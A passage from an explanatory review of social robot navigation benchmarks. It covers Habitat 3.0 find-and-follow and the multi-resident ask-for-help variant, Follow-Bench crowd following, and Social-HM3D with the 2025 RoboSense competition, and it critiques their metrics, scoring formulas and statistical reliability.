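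It is less clear that SDA works by tracking the humanoid's movement from moment to moment. When Scofano and colleagues let the adapter update ẑ only once every hundred steps, about four seconds, finding success fell from 0.91 to 0.85, but the following rate rose from 0.39 to 0.43 and episode success from 0.43 to 0.46. They suggest that slower updates make the robot's behaviour steadier. If so, up-to-date information about the humanoid's movement contributes little to following. The adapter also can't recover the position of a humanoid the sensors haven't detected, so part of the improvement in finding probably comes from better search behaviour learned in stage 1.

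The humanoid's speed affects the results far more than the choice between these two robots. When the humanoid moved at half speed, SDA's collision rate dropped from 57% to 13% and its episode success rose from 43% to 70% without retraining, although its following rate fell to 0.28. Half speed is 1.25 m/s, an ordinary walking pace, so these results are arguably the better guide to how the robot would perform in a home.

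Scofano and colleagues also watched 100 failed episodes at the normal speed. In 22 the robot never found the humanoid, and in 28 it had no room to get out of the way. Another 25 involved a blind spot, such as a corner or the robot's side, and in three the robot walked straight into the humanoid. In the remaining 22 the robot collided while backing up to make room, which is the behaviour that Puig and colleagues present as yielding.

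### Asking another resident

Homes often have more than one person in them, and extra people make the task much harder. Scofano and colleagues trained SDA with only one humanoid in the home. When they put it in homes with two, its episode success fell from 0.43 to 0.20, and with three it fell to 0.15.

Habitat 3.0c, released in July 2026, turns this situation into a benchmark. The home contains several humanoids, only one of whom is the target, and the robot can ask the others for help. In each episode, there is a 25% chance that the humanoids ignore the robot throughout. The simulator identifies the humanoids perfectly for the robot. This is also privileged information, and a real robot would need a reliable way to recognise Alex.

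Suppose the robot is looking for Alex and meets another resident in the hall. The simulator has kept a record of that resident's last encounter with Alex, and the reply contains five items:

- whether the resident has seen Alex;
- how long ago;
- where Alex was;
- which way Alex was heading;
- the path the resident has walked over the last 100 steps.

The resident might have passed Alex two seconds earlier, about 3 m ahead and slightly to the left, walking away to the right. A communication module, trained beforehand to predict the target's position from such replies, estimates where Alex is now. The policy uses the module's output when choosing where to go next. A "no" can also help, because the resident's path suggests where Alex is not. In tests with replies in ordinary sentences, the estimate was off by about 2.5 m on average when the resident had seen the target and about 3.8 m otherwise.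 That may be accurate enough to choose the right room, but the robot still needs its own sensors to follow the target.

Over 400 test episodes, the learned baseline achieved an episode success of 0.14 and SDA 0.16, compared with 0.40 and 0.43 in homes with one resident. The communication module raised the baseline's score to 0.24. That robot had 70 million more training steps than the original baseline, so the designers also trained other versions for longer:

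| Robot | Training steps | S | SPS | F | CR | Target-only CR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 million | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Baseline | 270 million | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Baseline that can ask, no module | 270 million | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Module in use from the start of training | 270 million | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
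| Module added to a trained robot | 270 million | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Compared with the baseline trained for equally long, the gain is eight points instead of ten, which is still unlikely to be due to chance over 400 episodes. Being able to ask did not by itself improve episode success. Replies are rare, so a robot that learns to navigate at the same time gets little practice at interpreting them. Training the module separately avoids this problem.

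Asking raises finding success but slightly lowers search efficiency, because the detour takes time. For example, if the fastest possible search takes 200 steps in each of ten episodes, a robot that never asks might find the target in seven of them, at step 350, for an SPS of 0.7 × 200/350 = 0.40. One that stops to ask might find the target in eight, at step 420, for an SPS of 0.8 × 200/420 = 0.38. The delay in the other seven episodes would lower SPS more than the extra success raises it. For a household robot, asking is usually still worthwhile, since arriving a few seconds late is better than not finding Alex at all. The loss of efficiency also depends on the setting. In tests with three humanoids, the robot with the module found the target more often and had an SPS at least as high as the baseline's.

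### Who the robot collides with

The best robot in the table still collides with a humanoid in 51% of episodes. Its target-only collision rate, which counts only collisions with the humanoid it is looking for, is 23%. If the first collision ends the episode, as in Habitat 3.0, the other 28% were collisions with bystanders. On the same assumption, the baseline with equal training hit the target in 24% of episodes and bystanders in 48%, so nearly all of the module's improvement came from fewer collisions with bystanders. Reporting only the target-only rate would have hidden both this improvement and the remaining danger to bystanders.

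The designers also hid each of the five items in turn to see which ones mattered. Episode success fell from 0.24 to between 0.18 and 0.22. Finding success stayed between 0.73 and 0.78, and search efficiency barely changed or even improved, but the collision rate rose to between 0.55 and 0.61. This is odd because the messages are about someone's whereabouts. The robot may use the replies to avoid people, or incomplete messages may disrupt a policy trained only with complete ones.

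Homes in the simulator are small, and three humanoids at full speed leave the robot little space. The designers therefore repeated the three-humanoid test at half speed, to imitate larger homes:

| Robot, three humanoids | ES, full speed | CR, full speed | ES, half speed | CR, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| SDA | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| With communication module | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

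The module helps at both speeds, but slowing the humanoids triples the baseline's episode success, a larger effect than any change to the robot. So a score on this task means little unless the humanoids' speed is also reported.

### Directions in ordinary language

Because people don't answer questions with coordinates, the designers used a language model, Qwen3-8B, to turn the structured replies into sentences, and trained a version of the robot on those. They then had 20 participants give the robot directions in their own words. Their directions were much vaguer than the language model's. One answer was "I met him 10 seconds ago", with no distance or direction.

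In a 100-episode test, the simulation paused whenever the robot asked for help so that a participant could reply. Episode success was 0.23 with the participants' replies, 0.20 with the language model's sentences and 0.24 with the structured data. Finding success was 0.72 with the participants' replies and 0.78 with the language model's sentences.

The designers conclude that the policy is highly robust to natural language. The result is encouraging, but with 100 episodes the standard error is about four percentage points, too large to tell 0.20 from 0.24. The robot also performed fairly well when the designers hid parts of the structured message, so it may tolerate vague directions partly because it doesn't depend much on the details.

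The participants answered questions but did not rate the robot, and none of the benchmark's measures covers the disruption caused by asking. A robot could score well even if it annoyed residents by stopping them every few minutes to ask where Alex went. Some residents may also object to a robot collecting reports of their movements from others in the household. The designers acknowledge this surveillance concern and say that real use would need explicit consent.

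### Newer scores and related tests

*CST-WM* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent scores on Habitat 3.0. Its robot predicts what its camera would see after each of many ten-move sequences. It picks the sequence that best keeps the target in view at a suitable distance, carries out the first move and plans again. It has a following rate of 0.53, a collision rate of 0.27 and an episode success of 0.61.

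These scores are much better than SDA's 0.39, 0.57 and 0.43 in the same table, but Hu and colleagues start each of these episodes with the target already in view and define success with a wider band of 1 to 3 m. The SDA and baseline rows match the earlier find-and-follow scores exactly, so those robots probably had to search first. A fairer comparison is with another planner that they adapted to the same test. It scored 0.41, 0.33 and 0.49, so Hu and colleagues' robot is still better, but by a smaller margin. On a real four-legged robot, their method succeeded in 20 of 30 trials, against 14 for an existing tracking method.

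In simulation, robots can achieve high success rates at following a target who is visible from the start. *TrackWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 92.2% on EVT-Bench, which tests this task, and 84.3% when other humanoids are present as distractions. The same method reaches only 49.0% in the unseen scenes of ForkTrack-Bench, another following benchmark, so the high scores may not carry over to new settings.

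Success is much lower when the robot must also search for someone it knows only from a description. *UESF-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Habitat 3.0 simulator to test robots on instructions such as finding a blond-haired man in a black leather jacket and following him. The robot has a colour camera and must recognise the target itself. The best of the paper's three models succeeded in 35% of episodes when the target was alone and 20% when two to seven other humanoids were present. It hit a humanoid in about a third of episodes in both cases.

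The other two models collided in only 6% or 7% of episodes, but they completed the task in 4% or 5%. Yu and colleagues count only collisions after the search, which favours robots that rarely complete the search. Their following ratio has a similar limitation because it also leaves out the search. With a single humanoid, both weaker models scored 0.85 on it.

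## Follow-Bench: following a person through a crowd

A robot following someone through a crowd has to stay with that person, keep clear of everyone else, and recover when someone steps in between. Suppose Alex is walking through a busy shopping mall with a robot following behind, carrying the bags, and a man cuts through the gap between them. The robot may hit him if it keeps going, but if it brakes, he blocks its view, and Alex may turn a corner before the robot can see past him.

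Ye, Situ and colleagues (2025) turned this task into a benchmark, *Follow-Bench*. The robot starts behind or beside one humanoid, the target, so it doesn't have to search for the target first. The other humanoids are bystanders.

### The simulated crowd

The simulator is two-dimensional. Seen from above, each humanoid is a disc 0.6 m across and the robot is a rectangle of about 0.7 by 0.55 m. Both have a top speed of 1.5 m/s. There are 16 kinds of scenario:

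- Eight test the target's path without bystanders. The target walks in triangles, squares or a figure of eight, makes a U-turn, goes back and forth, or turns at one of three angles.
- Four put the target in an open crowd of 5 to 30 humanoids, who circle, wander at random, walk parallel to each other or cross at right angles.
- Four add a layout: a corridor, an intersection, a doorway or a space full of obstacles.

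The humanoids plan their routes with A\* and avoid collisions using ORCA or the social force model (SFM). Ye and colleagues ran each setting 100 times with different bystander movements.

The robot detects obstacles with a laser scanner, but the simulator gives it the exact position of every humanoid in its line of sight. Because of this privileged information, the benchmark tests how the robot plans its movements, not whether it can recognise Alex.

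Ye and colleagues compare eight planners, which they re-implemented because few of the original developers had released complete code. Three use model predictive control (MPC), the family of methods that includes MPPI, and plan one or two seconds ahead. Plain MPC steers towards a single point at a set distance from the target. "MPC with trajectory" follows a predicted path and brakes when the prediction looks unreliable. "MPC with search" can also overtake whoever is blocking the view, or move with the crowd until there is an opening.

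The other five are an SFM planner, two versions of the dynamic window approach (DWA), BSO-HFC, which smooths a rough route into a curve, and a planner based on reinforcement learning. When the target disappears, most of the planners head for the position predicted from its recent motion.

### When closeness counts in the robot's favour

The time limits depend on N, the number of steps the target needs to finish its route without the robot there. Each episode lasts 2N steps. The main measures are:

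- **Avoidance success rate (ASR):** the share of episodes with no collision of any kind.
- **Search success rate (SSR):** the share of searches in which the robot finds the target again within 0.5N steps of losing it.
- **Success rate (SR):** the share of episodes with no collision in which the robot is tracking the target at the end, or finds it within 0.5N steps of the target finishing its route.
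- **Time in the target's personal zone:** the time the robot spends 0.45 to 1.2 m from the target.
- **Time in bystanders' private zones:** the time it spends less than 0.45 m from any bystander.

SR combines avoidance and tracking, but it isn't the product of ASR and SSR. A robot could lose the target for most of the episode, fail the search, and still succeed by meeting the target at the end.

Ye and colleagues also record path length, the share of time the target is visible, and jerk. They apply SPL to the robot's route back to a lost target.

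The zones use Hall's distances, but Ye and colleagues measure them between the edges of the two bodies rather than their centres. The default following distance of 1.5 m between centres therefore leaves a gap of roughly 0.8 m, near the middle of the target's personal zone.

Most benchmarks would penalize a robot for spending a whole episode that close to someone. Follow-Bench gives it full marks because Alex, unlike the woman in the corridor, asked for its company. The bags are also more useful within reach than 5 m back, and a small gap leaves less room for a stranger to step into. Habitat 3.0 rewards staying within 1 to 2 m of the person for similar reasons.

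The measure still relies on a guess about what Alex would like. Ye and colleagues note that the preferred position depends on the task, the robot's shape and the person being followed.

### Losing Alex without hitting anyone

Suppose Alex needs 40 seconds to walk 48 m through the mall, so the episode lasts 80 seconds and the robot has 20 seconds to find Alex again after each loss. The robot follows well for 16 seconds. Then the man cuts in and the robot brakes for him. By the time he has passed, Alex has turned a corner. The robot drives 6 m to where it expected Alex to be, finds nobody and waits there until the episode ends.

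The table compares this robot with one that loses Alex at the same moment but finds Alex again after 5 seconds. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Never finds Alex | Finds Alex after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance success | 1 | 1 |
| Search success | 0 | 1 |
| Overall success | 0 | 1 |
| Search SPL (4 m shortest route, 5 m taken) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Target visible | 20% | 94% |
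| Time in Alex's personal zone | 15 s | 72 s |
| Time in bystanders' private zones | 1 s | 4 s |
| Path length | 25 m | 50 m |

The robot that lost Alex scores the same on avoidance and better on the last two rows, where lower is better. It travelled less because it stopped following, and it disturbed fewer bystanders because it stood in an empty corner for the last minute. Its jerk would probably be lower too. These measures are informative only while the robot is still following the person.

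### Results with perfect information

The planners performed very differently in one crowded layout with 20 obstacles and 30 humanoids. The robot followed the person from behind at a distance of 1.5 m.

| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| MPC with trajectory | 52% |
| Plain MPC | 44% |
| BSO-HFC | 29% |
| DWA | 28% |
| DWA with trajectory | 22% |
| SFM | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4% |

Both MPC planners are clearly ahead of the rest, but it is unclear which of the two is better. With 100 episodes each, the standard error is about five percentage points, and Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in success rate among the MPC planners in the two settings where they tested for one.

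How the software represents obstacles mattered at least as much as the choice between these two. By default, plain MPC groups nearby laser readings into large boxes, which can merge two obstacles and close off the gap between them. When Ye and colleagues replaced the boxes with tighter circles, plain MPC's success rate rose to 56%.

Across the crowds and layouts, MPC with trajectory had the highest overall success rate. A planner that follows a path can go around a bystander and rejoin the path further along, whereas one that aims at a single point has trouble when a bystander is standing on it. The braking is a drawback when the target turns sharply, because the robot stops when it should be moving to a new position.

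In Ye and colleagues' first comparison, which tested six planners, plain MPC and MPC with search each had a success rate in crowds almost equal to its avoidance rate. Nearly all of these two planners' failures were therefore collisions, and the search method seldom had a chance to help.

Ye and colleagues also tested plain MPC and MPC with trajectory on a real wheeled robot, with three male participants and ten trials per scenario. Both planners ran on the robot, but Ye and colleagues accept that the trials were too limited to confirm the simulated ranking or to show that people find the robot comfortable. The interviews were qualitative, and the benchmark's own comfort measures cover only distance and smoothness.

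### Results with cameras

The successor, *Follow-Bench 2.0* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026), rebuilds the test in a realistic 3D simulator, where the robot no longer has perfect knowledge of where people are. The robot receives a description of the target, or a box marking the target in the first camera image, and must then keep track of the target using its own sensors. The bystanders react to the robot, but the target keeps to its route regardless.

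An episode now fails if the robot collides, stays more than 3 m from the target for too long, or ends more than 3 m away. Follow-Bench tests each robot in four settings at four levels of difficulty, with 50 episodes for each combination, or 800 in total.

Every successful episode is also free of collisions, so ASR minus SR is the share of episodes in which the robot hit nothing but failed to stay with the target. The middle column below shows this share.

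| Robot | SR | ASR | No collision, but lost target | Time in target's personal zone | Time in bystanders' private zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with trajectory | 51.6% | 68.1% | 16.5% | 92.8% | 11.0% |
| Plain MPC | 45.2% | 52.3% | 7.1% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| MPC with search | 38.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% | 35.5% | 4.3% |
| TrackVLA | 14.6% | 64.5% | 49.9% | 15.9% | 9.2% |
| OA-VAT | 14.2% | 78.2% | 64.0% | 9.4% | 7.2% |

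TrackVLA is a neural network that turns camera images and a description of the target into movement. OA-VAT combines a vision model with a simple controller that keeps the target in view. It has the best avoidance rate but the worst success rate. The difference is extreme at the street corner, where it avoided collisions in 97.5% of episodes and succeeded in 13.0%.

The scoring rule explains some of this. Tests of visual tracking often allow the target to be anywhere within 7.5 m, as long as it is in view, and developers built these two robots for that kind of test. A robot that kept Alex in view from a steady 4 m would fail every episode of *Follow-Bench 2.0*. Ye and colleagues attribute OA-VAT's low success rate to its longer following distance, which makes the target easier to lose behind someone. The results don't separate those losses from episodes in which the robot could see the target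 but was too far back.

MPC with search can lose the target for a different reason. It treats bystanders as sources of repulsion, which keeps the robot out of their private zones but can also push it away from where it last saw the target. By the time the robot has avoided them, the target may be out of reach.

Better recognition alone did not help MPC with trajectory, whose success rate was practically unchanged at 50.8% when Ye and colleagues gave it a larger network for telling people apart. The original benchmark paper ranks MPC with trajectory first in crowds and layouts, so its lead over plain MPC there seems to have stayed the same. Ye and colleagues instead say that plain MPC did best in the original benchmark, and they present the lead as a reversal caused by imperfect perception.

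### Close to the target or clear of bystanders

The conflict between staying close to the target and keeping away from bystanders is clearest in the open plaza, where streams of bystanders keep crossing the target's path. MPC with trajectory spent 97.8% of its time in the target's personal zone, but it spent 38.1% in bystanders' private zones (within 0.45 m) and collided in 69.5% of episodes. OA-VAT stayed farther back, spending only 10.9% of its time in the target's zone and 18.0% in bystanders' private zones, and it collided in 41.5% of episodes. It also had the highest success rate of any robot in the plaza, 40.0% compared with 25.0% for MPC with trajectory.

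At the street corner, where the crowd moves more regularly, staying close to the target hardly conflicted with keeping out of bystanders' space. MPC with trajectory stayed in the target's zone 99.1% of the time, was in a bystander's private zone 0.8% of the time, and succeeded in 95.4% of episodes. Staying close is a problem mainly when people need to pass through the space the robot would occupy.

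One response is to let the robot choose where to stand. Situ, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Adap-RPF*, generate 50 candidate positions in a half-ring behind the target and give each a cost. The cost rises if a bystander is likely to block the view from there, if the position is far from the robot's current or previous choice, and if it is too close to a bystander or at the wrong distance from the target. With d for the distance to the target and b for the distance to the nearest bystander, both in metres, the last two costs are:

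distance cost = 10 · (d − 1.5)²

bystander cost = ((1.2 − b) / (1.2 · b))², for b below 1.2

A position 0.8 m from a bystander's centre has a penalty of 0.17, while one that is clear of everyone but 15 cm too far from the target has a penalty of 0.23. Other things being equal, the robot will take the first position, although *Follow-Bench* would count it as an intrusion on the bystander. The penalty weights determine whose comfort takes priority, and Situ and colleagues set them by trial and error.

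*Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) uses a stricter test, with 40 humanoids in a walled space of up to 20 by 20 m. It counts the target as lost if the robot exceeds the permitted distance even once, so a robot that brakes for a bystander can fail the episode even if it catches up a moment later. The more lenient *Follow-Bench* is arguably closer to what Alex would want, since a short delay does little harm.

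### Walking side by side

The conflict is worst when the robot walks beside the target, a position that makes conversation easier and that people often find more comfortable. In the original benchmark, side-following succeeded in fewer than 30% of episodes at every corridor width, doorway width and obstacle count tested, and with cameras it almost never succeeded.

Two of the researchers steered a robot through the 3D settings by keyboard to check that the settings were possible, with 40 episodes in each position and setting. The table compares their success rates with those of MPC with trajectory.

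| Setting | Planner, behind | Researchers, behind | Planner, beside | Researchers, beside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open plaza | 25.0% | 77.5% | 4.0% | 77.5% |
| Street corner | 95.4% | 85.0% | 1.5% | 40.0% |
| Cluttered park | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 55.0% |
| Narrow passage | 86.9% | 65.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

All the automated robots scored zero in the park, where 35 bystanders share paths that in places fit only two people abreast. The researchers' results there show that the task is possible, though the comparison is rough because they used a different robot and could also see it from outside.

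MPC with trajectory also scored high for closeness in the park, spending 79.6% of its time within the target's personal zone, despite never completing an episode. Ye and colleagues calculate that share over "valid" steps, which may leave out the time after a failure.

In the narrow passage, the same planner succeeded in 86.9% of episodes when following from behind and in none when following from the side. Two friends walking together would go through one after the other and then walk side by side again. A robot would be allowed to do the same, because the benchmark doesn't count a temporary change of position as a failure, but the planners prioritize staying beside the target.

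## Social-HM3D: reaching a goal in rooms where people walk

The robots in the last three sections had to stay with one person. A delivery robot, like the corridor robot, has to reach a destination and get past people on the way. Social-HM3D tests this task in scanned buildings with simulated people. Several research groups have published scores on it, and a 2025 competition used it to rank teams with a single formula.

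### From empty homes to occupied ones

The task grew out of point-goal navigation, in which a robot receives the coordinates of a goal in an unfamiliar building and must reach it without a map. In 2021 the iGibson challenge, a competition named after its simulator, added moving humanoids. It had 15 homes with at most three per home, and the humanoids moved as rigid figures with no walking motion.

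*From Cognition to Precognition* replaced these homes with two larger collections made from 3D scans of real buildings. Social-HM3D has 844 scenes, including homes, offices and shops. Social-MP3D has 72 scenes, which the designers used only to test whether a robot trained on Social-HM3D could navigate them.

The number of humanoids depends on the floor area. Scenes of up to 40 m² have at most two, those of 40 to 80 m² have four, and larger ones have six. Each humanoid walks between two goals in the part of the building where the robot is working, at 0.8 to 1.2 times the robot's speed, and sometimes pauses on the way. The humanoids use ORCA to avoid collisions, but the designers note that the humanoids show no higher-level behaviour such as yielding.

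The robot has a depth camera and knows the direction and distance to its goal. At each step it can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The usual test has 1,087 episodes on Social-HM3D and 317 on Social-MP3D, each lasting up to 500 steps (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *SocialNav-Map*). To succeed, the robot must come within 0.2 m of the goal without hitting a humanoid.

### Falcon and its three penalties

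The benchmark came with its own baseline, Falcon, a neural network that turns depth images into movements. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for getting closer to the goal, a bonus for reaching it and a small cost for every step. Three penalties are then subtracted:

- **Collision:** a fixed amount for hitting an object and another for hitting a humanoid.
- **Closeness:** an amount proportional to e^(−d) for each humanoid at a distance d of less than 2 m. The factor is 0.15 at 1.9 m and 0.45 at 0.8 m.
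- **Blocking:** an amount for being where a humanoid is about to walk.

At time step t, the blocking penalty is:

r = β · Σₖ Σᵢ 1 / (k − t + 1)

Here β sets the size of the penalty. The sums cover the next H steps, from k = t + 1 to t + H, and every humanoid i whose expected position at step k is less than 0.05 m from the robot's. An overlap one step ahead adds β/2 to the penalty and an overlap five steps ahead adds β/6, so sooner overlaps are penalized more.

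Of the three, the blocking penalty comes closest to capturing what the corridor robot did wrong, because it can apply well before anyone touches. But it is very narrow. The bodies of the robot and a humanoid touch when their centres are 0.55 m apart, yet a robot due to pass 0.3 m from someone's centre gets no blocking penalty, even though it is heading for a collision. The penalty also depends on the forecast, so the robot is penalised for being in the woman's way if she is forecast to walk straight on, but not if the forecast already has her stepping aside.

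The closeness and blocking penalties also switch off within 2 m of the goal. This helps the robot finish when someone is standing nearby, but neither penalty then discourages it from crowding a person next to its destination.

The collision penalty is tiny compared with the reward for success. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *The RoboSense Challenge* that the team that won the 2025 competition raised Falcon's penalty for hitting a humanoid from 0.015 to 0.017, when the reward for a successful episode was about 10. The loss of that reward is the main deterrent to collisions, much as in Habitat 3.0, where a robot that collided lost the rest of its following time.

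During training, Falcon also has to estimate how many humanoids are present and where they are, and forecast where they will go next. The simulator supplies the correct answers as privileged information, which the robot doesn't need during testing. These extra tasks seem to matter more than the penalties. A plain point-goal policy succeeded in 40.9% of episodes and hit a humanoid in 53.5%. Adding only the forecasting task raised success to 54.0% and reduced collisions to 43.9%, while adding only the penalties resulted in 51.2% success and 48.1% collisions. With everything included, success was 55.2% and collisions were 43.0%.

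### The 2024 results

The designers compared Falcon with A\*, ORCA and Proximity-Aware, an earlier learned method that trains a robot to estimate people's distance and direction. ORCA had an advantage because it used privileged information. These are the original scores on Social-HM3D, in per cent. The last column, which the paper does not report, is the share of episodes in which the robot neither succeeded nor hit a humanoid.

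| Robot | SR | PSC | Human collision rate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A\* | 46.1 | 90.6 | 53.5 | 0.4 |
| ORCA | 38.9 | 90.6 | 47.5 | 13.6 |
| Proximity-Aware | 20.1 | 92.9 | 34.0 | 45.9 |
| Falcon | 55.2 | 89.6 | 43.0 | 1.9 |

Proximity-Aware has the best spacing and the fewest collisions, but it reaches the goal in only a fifth of episodes. In nearly half, it neither hits anyone nor reaches the goal. It may have waited too long for people to pass, got stuck, or stopped in the wrong place. The scores don't distinguish these cases, although only waiting shows consideration for people.

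PSC rewards both because it is a share of time steps. Suppose a robot passes too close to someone for five steps and reaches its goal after 50. Its PSC is 90%. If it instead gets stuck in an empty room until step 500, its PSC is 99%, even though the person it crowded had the same experience.

The A\* result also suggests that PSC doesn't reliably measure social comfort. A\* makes no attempt to avoid people, yet its PSC is one point higher than Falcon's. Most of the time nobody is nearby, so a robot that ignores people can score about 90%. The designers think existing measures may put social comfort ahead of finishing the task, but failing to measure comfort reliably would be a more basic problem.

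The original path-efficiency results need some caution. Falcon's SPL was 55.15%, identical to its success rate, which would mean that every successful route was the shortest possible. That is hard to believe for a robot that steers around people. When Zhang and colleagues reran Falcon, they got an SPL of 49.3% and a success rate of 53.8%. Its success rate on Social-MP3D also fell, from 55.1% in the original paper to 48.5% in theirs.

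### Winning the RoboSense competition

In 2025 the RoboSense challenge, a set of robotics competitions held with the IROS conference, included a social navigation track based on Social-HM3D. Teams could train on the public scenes, and the organisers ranked them on about 500 hidden episodes. The ranking used the same formula as the corridor example:

Total = 0.4 · SR + 0.3 · SPL + 0.3 · PSC

The table shows how the winning team, Are Ivan, and the Falcon baseline earned their points.

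| | Are Ivan: score | Are Ivan: points | Falcon: score | Falcon: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 66.0 | 26.4 | 54.0 | 21.6 |
| SPL | 59.8 | 17.9 | 50.0 | 15.0 |
| PSC | 86.3 | 25.9 | 86.3 | 25.9 |
| Total | | 70.2 | | 62.5 |

The winner's whole lead came from reaching more goals by efficient routes, and none of it came from personal space, which counts for 30% of the score.

The same was true further down the leaderboard. *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception*, the runner-up's report, lists the full results in 16 rows. One is Falcon itself, and two more match it to four decimal places, probably because those teams submitted it unchanged. Across all 16, PSC ranged only from 85.8% to 86.9%, a difference of 0.3 points in the total score, while success rates ranged from 54.0% to 66.0%, a difference of 4.8 points. Every entry therefore received about 26 points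 for personal space, and the ranking depended almost entirely on the rest of the score.

Kong and colleagues conclude that all five prize-winning teams improved on Falcon in success, efficiency and personal space. The leaderboard supports only the first two claims, because all five teams scored slightly lower than Falcon on personal space compliance (PSC), though the differences are too small to matter.

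All five teams built on Falcon. The team Are Ivan trained its robot repeatedly on the robot's own most successful episodes. The runner-up's robot learned to assign each humanoid a risk score, which was 1 within 2 m and fell to 0 at 4 m. Another team, DUO, blacked out random rectangles in the depth images so that its robot would get used to people blocking its view. These are sensible ways to make a robot more reliable, but nothing in the results suggests that they made it keep a better distance from people.

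The top places were also close. Are Ivan's robot succeeded in 330 of 500 episodes (66.0%) and the runner-up's in 328 (65.6%). The standard error is about two percentage points, so another set of episodes could easily have changed the order.

### Collisions outside the formula

Are Ivan's robot hit a humanoid in 162 of 500 episodes (32.4%). The formula has no term for these collisions, but the runner-up's report points out that they still count indirectly, because a robot that hits someone fails the episode. This indirect effect is large. Are Ivan's robot failed in 34.0% of episodes, so nearly all of its failures were collisions, and the same is true of the other leading entries.

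The formula gives a robot that stops short of someone and runs out of time the same zero for success as one that drives into them. Team MW had the lowest collision rate, 30.8%, and the highest PSC, but finished tenth. In 7% of its episodes, the robot neither arrived nor hit anyone. In a hospital, MW's robot might well be the better choice, since an undelivered parcel is easier to put right than an injury.

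Zhang and colleagues use a different formula for the same benchmark, with an explicit reward for avoiding collisions:

Final score = 0.4 · SR + 0.2 · SPL + 0.2 · PSC + 0.2 · (100 − human collision rate)

Applying this to the competition would move MW only from tenth to eighth and leave Are Ivan in first place, because a weight of 0.2 is too small to outweigh the advantage in success and efficiency.

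When methods perform similarly, however, their ranking depends on the formula. Zhang and colleagues' SocialNav-Map needs no training. It draws a map from depth images, marks the places where humanoids are likely to walk next as obstacles, and plans a route around them. In the same comparison, it succeeded in 51.7% of episodes and Falcon in 53.8%, but its collision rate was lower, at 30.4% against Falcon's 41.6%.

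| Formula | SocialNav-Map | Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| RoboSense | 60.6 | 63.2 |

The paper reports a score of 60.4 for Falcon under the first formula, but its figures give 61.0, which reduces SocialNav-Map's small lead to 0.2 points. Under the competition's formula, Falcon leads by 2.6 points. SocialNav-Map receives the humanoids' positions and orientations as input, while Falcon must infer their positions from depth images, so SocialNav-Map's low collision rate is less impressive than it looks.

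### Half a metre from what?

The competition's PSC threshold is also ambiguous, because both reports on the metric give it as 0.5 m without specifying whether that is the distance between centres or the gap between bodies.

The original benchmark set the threshold at 1.0 m. *Think When It Matters* (Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and measures distance from the robot's centre to the humanoid's. The two bodies touch when their centres are 0.55 m apart, so a threshold of 1.0 m leaves a gap of 0.45 m between them, the outer edge of Hall's intimate distance.

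A threshold of 0.5 m between centres would make no sense, because the robot and a person already touch when their centres are 0.55 m apart. A robot could touch someone and still comply. Violations would also be extremely rare, since the two bodies would have to overlap by 5 cm, yet every team's robot broke the rule in about 14% of steps.

The organisers therefore probably either measured the gap between bodies or kept the original threshold of 1.0 m between centres. The two are almost the same, because a gap of 0.5 m puts the centres 1.05 m apart. Falcon's scores fit this explanation, since its PSC was 89.5% in the first phase of the competition and 89.6% in the original paper, which used the 1.0 m threshold.

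This slightly changes the corridor example from the start, which measured the 0.5 m threshold between centres. With either of the likelier readings, both robots lose one step out of ten, and the inconsiderate robot still scores higher, at 0.97 against 0.94 for the considerate one.

The two reports also give different limits for how close a robot must get to the goal to count as reaching it. Kong and colleagues give 0.2 m, while the runner-up's report gives 1.0 m. A larger limit makes success easier, so anyone comparing a new robot with the leaderboard would need to check the evaluation code.

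### The newest scores on Social-HM3D

Two methods from 2026 have higher reported success rates than Falcon on the public test episodes. The robot in *NavThinker* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) predicts how its surroundings would change after each of its four possible moves before it chooses one. Ahmadi and colleagues' robot, HUMA, normally uses Falcon's policy. When it has recently been too close to a humanoid, it hands control to a vision-language model, a network that takes both pictures and text.

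| Robot | SR | SPL | PSC | Human collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, as rerun for NavThinker | 56.3 | 52.1 | 89.8 | 41.2 |
| NavThinker | 59.5 | 55.0 | 89.9 | 39.1 |
| HUMA, simulator paused | 62.1 | 54.5 | 92.3 | 34.5 |
| HUMA, realistic timing | 56.9 | 52.3 | 91.6 | 40.2 |

HUMA's best result is the highest published success rate on these episodes, but it depends on everyone in the building standing still while the vision-language model answers, which takes about 2.4 seconds. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that this pause, which they use in the main test, is unrealistic. With more realistic timing, HUMA does about as well as Falcon and worse than NavThinker. HUMA also gets the true distance to the nearest humanoid from the simulator. In a demonstration on a real robot, an external motion-capture system supplied that distance.

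The sample may also be small. The paper reports a success rate of 62.07% for HUMA on Social-HM3D, which matches 108 successes out of 174 episodes but no whole number out of 1,087. HUMA's other success and collision rates on the benchmark also fit 174 episodes. With that many episodes, the standard error would be almost four percentage points, more than HUMA's lead over NavThinker. Ahmadi and colleagues also tried five settings for the switch between the two policies. Success rates ranged from 55.7% to 62.1% with no clear trend, so the highest is probably partly luck.

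HUMA's advantage is much larger on Social-MP3D, where it succeeded in 70.4% of episodes and hit a humanoid in 20.8%, compared with 51.7% and 40.7% for Falcon. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but the paper has no test with realistic timing on Social-MP3D.

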